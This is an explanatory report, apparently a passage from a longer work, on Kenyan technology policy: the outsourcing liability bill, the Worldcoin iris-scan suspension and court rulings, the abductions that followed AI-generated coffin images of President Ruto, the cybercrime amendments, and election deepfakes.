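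TechCabal's *Kenya proposes new law to hold outsourcing firms liable for employee claims* interpreted the bill this way. A commercial lawyer told the publication that rigid liability rules might deter outsourcing companies worried about costs. On that view, the bill could hinder the jobs programme it is meant to support.

Critics are more concerned about whether client companies could still be sued. The text as introduced, reproduced in Mzalendo's *The Business Laws (Amendment) Bill, 2024* (2024), does not name client companies or give anyone immunity. TIME therefore overstated when it wrote that the bill "explicitly prevents" clients such as Meta or OpenAI from being drawn into lawsuits against their contractors.

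The critics still have a serious argument, but it depends on how judges would interpret the section. If Parliament makes one company responsible for "any claim", it could seem to imply that nobody else is. The duty to provide tools could also weaken the moderators' evidence. They can now point to Meta's control of the software as a sign that Meta was really their employer. Under section 5A, the outsourcing company would have to provide the tools whoever owned them, so Meta could argue that its software doesn't prove who employed the moderators.

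But section 5A does not make the outsourcing company *solely* responsible. Courts often hold two parties liable for the same injury, and a judge could read the section as letting workers sue the outsourcing company without barring them from suing its client too. The bill would also still define an employer as someone who has entered into a contract of service, and Kenyan law already allows such contracts to be unwritten. A court could continue to find an unwritten contract between a client and a contractor's staff.

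The bill would probably not end the existing suits either. Mutemi told TIME in 2024 that they could proceed whatever happened to employment law, because they rest on constitutional rights. In August 2025 she said the bill "grants immunity to tech companies", according to Nation's *Kenyan draft law sparks outrage for shielding tech companies from lawsuits* (2025). Her earlier statement is more precise. The main risk is to future workers with ordinary claims over pay or dismissal, who might find it harder to bring the client into the case. Parliament could remove most of that risk by adding a sentence saying that section 5A does not limit anyone else's liability.

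### The bill in Parliament

In June 2025 Cheruiyot thanked senators for suggesting changes and urged them to file amendments before the final vote. The Parliament of Kenya's *The Hansard* (2025) records that on 7 August the Senate, sitting as a committee, approved every clause by 28 votes to nil and reported the bill "without amendments". Clauses 10 to 12 therefore stayed as Cheruiyot had introduced them. The Senate passed the bill at third reading the same day. Nation wrongly reported that it was "passed into law", as the bill also needs the National Assembly's approval and the president's signature.

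The workers' associations objected to the process as well as the bill's contents. They said they had asked the Senate for a hearing in March 2025 and submitted four detailed memoranda by April, but that senators adopted none of their proposals and the bill went to second reading without a committee report. The Ministry of Trade, Investments and Industry had held workshops in September 2024, according to its *Explainer of the Proposed Business Laws (Amendment) Bill, 2024* (2024). But these covered broad subjects such as investment incentives and exports and took place before either bill was published, so they don't address the complaint about the Senate's conduct in 2025.

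The Oversight Lab, a group that campaigns for accountability in Africa's technology sector, and 35 other petitioners, including content moderators and ride-hailing drivers, asked the High Court to stop the National Assembly from considering the bill. Nderi (2025) reported in *Tech workers challenge bill that prioritizes foreign investment over worker rights* that the petitioners blamed the bill on intense lobbying by large technology companies and their local contractors. Cheruiyot has said that "industry players" asked for the change, but did not name them. Meta told TIME that it had not advocated for it. So there is good evidence that the industry lobbied for the change, but not that Meta did.

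According to Lawi's *Court declines to halt controversial business laws bill* (10 June 2026), Justice Bahati Mwamuye dismissed the petition as premature. He reasoned that a bill is not yet law, that the National Assembly could still amend or reject it, and that the petitioners could put their case to its members. He did not rule on whether the bill is constitutional and left the workers free to return to court if Parliament violates their rights.

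In early July the bill was at second reading in the National Assembly, which planned to resume debate on 28 July. Mzalendo's record still showed no presidential assent on 21 November, nearly two years after Ruto said the law had changed. Five days later Ruto signed six other bills, all from the National Assembly, according to allAfrica's *Ruto Signs Six Bills Into Law Covering Pensions, Breastfeeding and Justice* (2026).

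### Jobs and liability

Cheruiyot made the fullest argument for the bill in the Senate on 11 June 2025. He said investors judge Kenya by numbers, not with empathy. Mzalendo's *Hansard Summary* (2025) records his estimate that outsourcing employs perhaps 100,000 Kenyans, compared with at least three to four million people in India and the Philippines. He insists that the bill would make Kenya more attractive to outsourcing companies without weakening worker protections.

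Cheruiyot's comparison is less striking after adjusting for population. India and the Philippines together have about 28 times as many people as Kenya, which explains most of the gap he described. The Philippines alone would have been a stronger comparison, since it has about 1.8 million outsourcing workers and roughly twice Kenya's population. Kenya's outsourcing industry has room to grow, but he did not show that liability for client companies is holding it back, rather than, say, unreliable electricity or the Philippines' long head start.

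Kimani Ichung'wah, the majority leader in the National Assembly, made a different case, telling members that the Employment Act was designed for people with an appointment letter and a fixed place of work, and that clause 10 would fully recognise remote workers, according to allAfrica's *Parliament Proposes Law to Recognise Remote Workers* (2026). The clause would help some people, but it would probably do little for freelancers who find clients online, since the new definition still covers only people employed for wages or a salary.

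Mutemi agrees that the law needs updating for new kinds of work and wants more jobs for young people, but she rejects the idea that Kenya must accept exploitation to get them. Joan Kinyua, who leads the Data Labelers Association, has warned the National Assembly against acting on a bill that the Senate passed without proper public participation. Frida Mwangi of the Kenya Union of Gig Workers called it "a good bill" overall but said it overlooks the workers attached to outsourcing companies. Wycliffe Alutalala, who chairs the Africa Tech Workers Movement and has driven for Uber for 11 years, wants clause 10 to classify workers hired online as employees. He said Uber pays no health or pension contributions for him.

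Odanga Madung, a technology analyst in Nairobi, attributed Ruto's stance to politics, saying that cases like the one against Meta get in the way of the jobs Ruto promised. Madung told TIME that the president is, in effect, telling young Kenyans that the lawsuits threaten their future.

On 16 April 2026, Sama gave notice that it would lay off 1,108 people in Nairobi because Meta had ended a major contract, Capital FM reported in *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026). The contract must have been separate from the original moderation work, which Sama had stopped three years earlier. Sama said it had tried to keep the work and that client programmes in its industry "evolve".

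Supporters of the bill can take the layoffs as a warning that foreign clients leave easily and that Kenya should give them fewer reasons to. But Sama did not blame the lawsuits, and Meta had evidently been willing to buy work from Sama while the cases were going on. The Oversight Lab draws the opposite lesson, saying that outsourcing leaves workers pursuing claims against a contractor while another company benefits. It wants compensation for the workers, investigations of the companies and tighter regulation of outsourcing.

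The layoffs support the Oversight Lab's point about who holds the power. More than a thousand people lost their jobs because of Meta's decision, but Sama had to carry out the redundancies. Under the Employment Act, Sama owes each of them at least 15 days' pay for every full year of service. Meta doesn't have the same obligation unless a court finds that it was also their employer.

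## The Worldcoin suspension and AI-generated images of Ruto

In 2023 Worldcoin, another venture with ties to OpenAI, offered Kenyans money for scans of their eyes. Ruto's government registered the companies behind it, then suspended the project. At the end of 2024, several young Kenyans disappeared after sharing AI-generated pictures of Ruto in a coffin. The High Court later found the eye scans unlawful, and in 2026 it struck down parts of a cybercrime law that Ruto had signed.

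### What Worldcoin offered for a scan

Worldcoin is a digital identity and cryptocurrency project that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, co-founded with Alex Blania. Its premise is that AI will make it hard to tell people from software online. A metal sphere called an Orb photographs a person's face and irises, and software turns the iris pattern into a code. The person receives a digital ID as proof of being human, plus some of the project's tokens. Two companies called Tools for Humanity, one in San Francisco and one in Berlin, run the project. Mureithi (2024), in *Five Things to Learn from Kenya's Inquiry into Worldcoin's Activities*, quotes their longer-term hope of building the infrastructure for a universal basic income.

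Worldcoin began collecting data in Kenya in May 2021, according to CIPIT's *Kenya High Court’s Worldcoin Determination*, but most Kenyans heard of it only at its public launch in July 2023. Agents earned a daily commission for signing people up in shopping malls, and large crowds queued at a conference centre in Nairobi. Meyer (2023) reported in *Kenya becomes the first country to suspend Sam Altman’s Worldcoin A.I.-crypto scheme* that more than 350,000 Kenyans joined and were offered 25 tokens each. Most estimates valued the 25 tokens at about 7,000 shillings (a little over $50), or roughly ten days of Kenya's national income per head.

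Kenya's Data Protection Act requires consent to be free, specific and informed. Someone who badly needs 7,000 shillings may not feel free to refuse an iris scan, and may not learn much in a long queue about where the scan will go. The stakes are higher than with most personal data because people can't replace an iris as they would a stolen password.

### The regulator and the suspension

The Office of the Data Protection Commissioner, Kenya's data regulator, learned of Worldcoin in 2022, when BuzzFeed asked about it for a story. On 23 June, the regulator told Tools for Humanity to restrict its use of Kenyans' data for 60 days or until it gave a clear lawful basis, whichever came later. The company's lawyers replied on 14 September that their clients would go ahead anyway. The next day, the regulator gave Tools for Humanity's Berlin company a registration certificate. These dates come from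 the High Court of Kenya's *Republic v Tools for Humanity Corporation (US) & 8 others* (2025). The San Francisco company got its certificate in April 2023, and six weeks later the regulator ordered both companies to stop collecting sensitive data. They launched to the public in July.

Kithure Kindiki, then the interior minister, suspended Worldcoin on 2 August 2023. Bloomberg's *Kenya Suspends Eyeball-Scanning Crypto Project Worldcoin* quotes him as requiring public agencies to certify "the absence of any risks to the general public" before the ban could be lifted. On 14 August the High Court barred the companies from collecting more data or using what they already had. The regulator cancelled both certificates on 5 September.

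The company told the regulator that the iris codes were already in the United States and that the face and iris images were in Italy or South Africa. In January 2024 Justice Kanyi Kimondo ordered the company to preserve everything while investigations continued. In his ruling, the High Court of Kenya's *Office of the Data Protection Commissioner v Tools for Humanity Corporation* (2024), he wrote that the breaches "speak volumes about the laxity" of the regulator's office and called the late cancellation a poor attempt to cover up negligence.

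That is harsh, but the September 2022 certificate is hard to defend. In its favour, the regulator had objected to the project more than a year before any minister acted, and it had few ways to make a foreign company obey. Immaculate Kassait, the data commissioner, told MPs that her staff could investigate but not arrest anyone.

### Parliament and the police

A committee of MPs questioned Blania and reported in late September 2023. It found that Tools for Humanity had broken the data protection, consumer protection and cybercrime acts and had no legal mandate to do business in Kenya. It also considered the project's aim of decentralising money a threat to statehood and wanted the government to block its websites, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Ad Hoc Committee Report on inquiry into Worldcoin activities in Kenya*.

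Nation's *MPs censure CS Eliud Owalo over misleading report on Worldcoin* reported that the MPs also accused Worldcoin of "acts of espionage". They censured Owalo, Ruto's minister for the digital economy at the time, for misleading the country about the project. Good evidence supports the findings on registration and consent, but the espionage charge looks exaggerated because agents gathered the scans openly in shopping malls.

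In a letter of 14 June 2024, detectives told Worldcoin's lawyers that the Director of Public Prosecutions had ordered them to close the file. Kagonye (2024), in *DPP orders closure of Worldcoin inquiry file*, reported that the police did not think Worldcoin's activities met the threshold for criminal charges. Citizen Digital reported in *Kenya drops probe into Worldcoin after 2023 suspension* that the detectives also advised the company to register as a business and get the right licences. Tools for Humanity said it would start signing people up again soon.

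Kindiki told MPs that the US government had been pressing Kenya to lift the suspension and that Kenya had stayed "adamant and firm", according to NTV Kenya's *Kenya unmoved by US push to lift WorldCoin suspension*. If anything, his remarks suggest that the ministry was resisting, and they are not evidence that the US influenced the closure of the police file.

### The 2025 judgment

Five civil society organisations, led by the Katiba Institute, sued over Worldcoin in August 2023. The companies behind the project objected that none of the five had undergone an eye scan. Justice Roselyne Aburili let the case proceed because Kenya's constitution allows anyone to sue in the public interest. On 5 May 2025 she ruled that Worldcoin's collection of biometric data (body measurements that can identify a person) was unlawful and violated the right to privacy.

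Aburili found several faults unrelated to the tokens. Some of the companies had never registered. They had failed to carry out a proper data protection impact assessment, a study of the risks to the people whose data a company plans to use. Tools for Humanity had sent the regulator a document with that title in June 2022, but the regulator did not consider it adequate. Aburili also found no evidence that the companies had met the legal conditions for sending the data abroad.

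On consent, Aburili reasoned that the tokens could be an "irresistible incentive" for vulnerable people who did not know their rights. The companies replied that participation was voluntary and that they had not paid for data in ordinary currency. They are partly right. People accept money to join medical trials, and payment does not make a choice unfree just because the person is poor. She moved rather quickly from observing that tokens raise questions about consent to concluding that nobody had consented freely.

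But her ruling does not depend on that step. She also found that the companies' disclosures were vague and that agents often installed the app and accepted the terms for users. Those users could not have given informed consent.

The judgment prohibits the companies from collecting iris data in Kenya without an adequate impact assessment, or with consent that they obtained by offering the cryptocurrency. It does not ban Worldcoin permanently. Aburili also gave the companies seven days to delete the data they had, under the regulator's supervision. She ordered no compensation for the people they had scanned.

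On 20 January 2026, more than eight months later, the regulator announced that Tools for Humanity had deleted all the biometric data, according to Capital FM's *ODPC Confirms Deletion of Kenyans’ Biometric Data by Worldcoin* (2026). The deletion may have happened much earlier, since *Why Worldcoin has deleted data collected from Kenyans* (Kagonye, 2026) reports that Kassait had already briefed MPs on it in May 2025. The Katiba Institute welcomed the news and credited the regulator with ensuring full compliance.

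Tools for Humanity had described Worldcoin's first phase to the regulator as a "Field Test or Machine Learning Phase". If it trained its iris-recognition software on images of Kenyans' eyes during that phase, deleting the images would not undo the training.

### Ruto's meetings with Altman

Ruto met Altman in San Francisco on 15 September 2023, ten days after the regulator cancelled the certificates and two days after MPs questioned Blania. Muia (2023), in *President Ruto meets WorldCoin founder Sam Altman during US tech visit*, reported the meeting but included no comment from Ruto on Worldcoin. Techweez (2023) wrote that it was unclear what the two men discussed. Altman's role at OpenAI could alone explain the meeting, since Ruto also met the heads of Apple and Intel on the trip.

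There is little sign that Ruto protected the company behind Worldcoin. After he met its co-founder, the suspension stayed in place and the regulator kept pursuing the company in court. But he should have expected the meeting to raise suspicion, because his own government was investigating the company at the time, and especially because he didn't explain what they talked about.

Ruto and Sam Altman met again on 17 June 2026, at the G7 summit in France. This time Ruto himself announced what they had discussed, a plan to make Nairobi the first home in Eastern Africa of the OpenAI Academy, a training programme. TechCabal's *What Ruto’s meeting with Sam Altman tells us about Kenya’s AI ambitions* (2026) complained, reasonably given what happened at Olkaria, that Kenya "celebrates conversations as though they were investments".

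### The 2024 protests and the coffin images

The 2024 finance bill would have raised taxes on a wide range of goods and services when many young Kenyans could not find steady work. They organised against it on TikTok and X, mostly without party leaders. On 25 June, after MPs passed the bill, protesters broke into Parliament and police fired on the crowd. Ruto announced the next day that he would not sign the bill. Dozens of people died in the protests that year.

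Online mockery of Ruto continued after the bill was dropped, and by December 2024 it included AI-generated images of him lying in a coffin. Anyone with a phone could now make such an image in about a minute, without knowing how to edit photographs.

According to ABC News' *Kenya human rights groups raise concerns over abductions of government critics*, four social media users went missing over one weekend that month after sharing AI-generated images of Ruto. A state body, the Kenya National Commission on Human Rights, said this brought the number of abductions since June to 82. Most of those abductions therefore happened before the images were shared, so the images are better understood as one trigger in a longer campaign against critics than as its cause.

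The best-known cases are Billy Mwangi, then 24, and the cartoonist Gideon Kibet, known as Kibet Bull. DW reported that both had shared AI images of Ruto in a coffin. The Standard's *Student on trial for fake caption of President Ruto's 'funeral'* instead linked Kibet's disappearance to his cartoons of the president, which, if right, means that drawing Ruto could be as dangerous as sharing AI images of him.

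On 30 December Justice Bahati Mwamuye ordered the authorities to bring six missing men to court by 11 the next morning, or give a valid reason for holding them. He also summoned the police chief, Douglas Kanja (Citizen Digital, *High Court orders police to free 6 abducted Kenyans*, 2024). That day in Nairobi, police used tear gas on a sit-down protest against the abductions and arrested Senator Okiya Omtatah, who had joined it.

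After the deadline passed, Mwangi, Kibet, Kibet's brother Ronny Kiplagat, Peter Muteti and Bernard Kavuli reappeared in early January, each in a different part of the country. Mwangi had vanished from a barbershop in Embu and turned up in Nyeri 15 days later. His family said he looked frail and took him to hospital, according to The Standard's *Court directs Police IG Kanja, DCI to produce four men abducted*.

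Two other men named in the petition, Steve Mbisi Kavingo and Kelvin Muthoni, were still missing when Mwamuye dismissed it. Nation's *Where are they?* reported that he ruled the petitioners had not shown that the police were holding the two men.

### Who was responsible?

Kanja denied that the police had the missing men. In January 2025 he testified in a separate case that three others who had disappeared in December were not in police custody. Minutes later, a lawyer for one of the families told reporters that they had identified the body of Justus Mutumwa, 33, at the city mortuary, according to OCCRP.

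The dismissal of the petition does not clear the police, because the families had to prove who was holding the men and the abductors would have most of the evidence for that. Circumstantial evidence does point towards the state. The victims were critics of the government, and petitioners said the abductors used vehicles like those in police operations. The Standard also reported that Kiplagat's abductors took him from a police post, which would be hard to do without officers noticing. None of this shows that Ruto ordered or knew about any particular abduction.

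According to ABC News' *Politician among protesters arrested in Kenya*, Ruto said on 28 December that the government would stop the abductions. Critics could take this as an admission that the government's own officers were behind them, because those are the people it can most easily stop. But it could also be an ordinary promise to catch those responsible.

Ruto addressed the images on 10 January 2025, days after the five men had reappeared. Kenyans.co.ke's *Ruto Breaks Silence on Coffin Images Shared on Social Media* reports that he accused politicians of paying young people to make the images. He said people who put their leaders in coffins today would do the same to their parents tomorrow and eventually start killing each other. He told them to use the internet to create jobs instead.

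A picture of a dead president can be a threat as well as a joke, so Ruto's worry about violence is not absurd. But if the police thought one of these images was a threat, they could have charged its author and let a court decide. Mwangi and Kibet were instead held captive for about two weeks without the chance to have a court decide their cases.

### Satire, false information and deepfakes

A deepfake is an image, recording or video made or altered with AI that shows a real person doing or saying something they did not. The coffin pictures of Ruto fit that definition, but he was appearing in public almost every day, so few people could have taken them for news, and they worked as satire or as a cruel wish for his death.

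The case of David Mokaya, a finance student at Moi University, is less clear. Police arrested him in late 2024 over a picture of a funeral procession with a caption saying Ruto's body was leaving a Nairobi funeral home. AFP (2025) quoted his lawyer calling the post political satire. A false caption on an ordinary picture can mislead people without AI, and someone scrolling quickly might have believed this one.

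Prosecutors charged Mokaya with publishing false information under the cybercrime act of 2018. A Nairobi magistrate acquitted him in February 2026. According to Nation, she found no direct evidence linking him to the post and criticised the police for obtaining his data from Safaricom without a court order. Walter (2026) reported in *Free at last! Student charged for sharing image of ‘Ruto’s funeral procession’* that investigators had also examined his devices without valid authority.

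Kenyans can therefore learn little from the acquittal about whether such a post is legal. Mokaya, a student, demanded 200 million shillings (about $1.5 million) in compensation, and the High Court temporarily barred the police from sharing his personal data. The state had taken his data in a way similar to the unlawful collection for which it had held Worldcoin to account.

In January 2026 another magistrate acquitted Nuru Okanga, an opposition supporter whom prosecutors accused of threatening Ruto in a TikTok video. Nairobi Leo reported that investigators had not shown that he made or posted the video. His case did not involve AI either.

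A better example of a deceptive image from that same month showed Alfred Mutua, one of Ruto's ministers, kneeling before the president. In the real photograph, Mutua was standing beside him on a stage. The Star (2026) reported that Mutua posted the two versions side by side and asked people to check their sources. This was a sensible response that required no arrest.

### The cybercrime amendments

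Ruto signed the Computer Misuse and Cybercrimes (Amendment) Act on 15 October 2025. Parliament had published the first draft in August 2024, about six weeks after he gave up the finance bill. The act let the government's National Computer and Cybercrimes Coordination Committee block websites and apps that promoted unlawful activities or religious extremism. It also widened the offence of phishing (tricking people into giving away information such as passwords) to cover phone calls as well as emails.

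The case for the act rests on the harms it names, including terrorism, child sexual exploitation and fraud. A site that hosts videos of child abuse does more damage every hour it stays online, and a committee can act faster than a judge.

Human Rights Watch accepted that the provisions could serve legitimate aims but called for their repeal because they were so loosely worded. It feared that officials could use the phishing clause against people who phone or email their MPs to complain, which Kenyans had been doing in growing numbers. It also objected to the older offence of cyber harassment, which covers messages that are "grossly offensive" or that "detrimentally" affect someone. Somebody would probably find many coffin pictures grossly offensive. The offence carries a maximum penalty of ten years in prison, a fine of 20 million shillings, or both.

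The High Court suspended parts of the harassment section on 22 October 2025, a week after Ruto signed the amendments. In a judgment reported on 2 July 2026, Justice Patricia Nyaundi struck down the committee's power to block websites. According to ARTICLE 19's *Court Strikes Down Unconstitutional Provisions of Kenya’s Cybercrimes Amendment Act* (2026), she considered this power censorship in advance, because officials could decide what was offensive and have it removed without asking a judge. She also struck down an offence of sending messages "likely" to cause someone to commit suicide, on the ground that people could not tell beforehand what would be a crime.

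Human Rights Watch had thought that another section of the final act now required a court's involvement in blocking, an improvement on the 2024 draft. Nyaundi evidently did not think this safeguard was enough. ARTICLE 19, one of the petitioners, calls the judgment a victory, but its scope is limited. Nyaundi did not rule that the state may never block a website, and neither provision was the one prosecutors had used against Mokaya. The Court of Appeal could also overturn the High Court's judgment.

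### Deepfakes and the 2027 election

The general election in August 2027 will make deceptive deepfakes more dangerous. A fake recording of a candidate withdrawing, or of an election official announcing false results, could mislead voters in the hours before anyone corrects it. Mutua's method works when there is an original photograph to compare with the fake, but an invented phone call has no original, so the candidate can only deny it.

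The lack of a dedicated AI budget, which Kihaki connected to the election, matters because checking recordings quickly and publishing the findings takes paid staff. A rule against election deepfakes would also need a narrow definition, such as realistic fakes meant to deceive voters about a candidate or the voting process. That definition would cover the invented phone call but not the coffin pictures.

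Voters also have to believe whoever tells them a recording is fake. The police would be a poor choice for that job after the Mokaya case. Voters would be more likely to believe an electoral commission or a group of newsrooms, particularly if it corrected fakes that helped Ruto as readily as those that hurt him.
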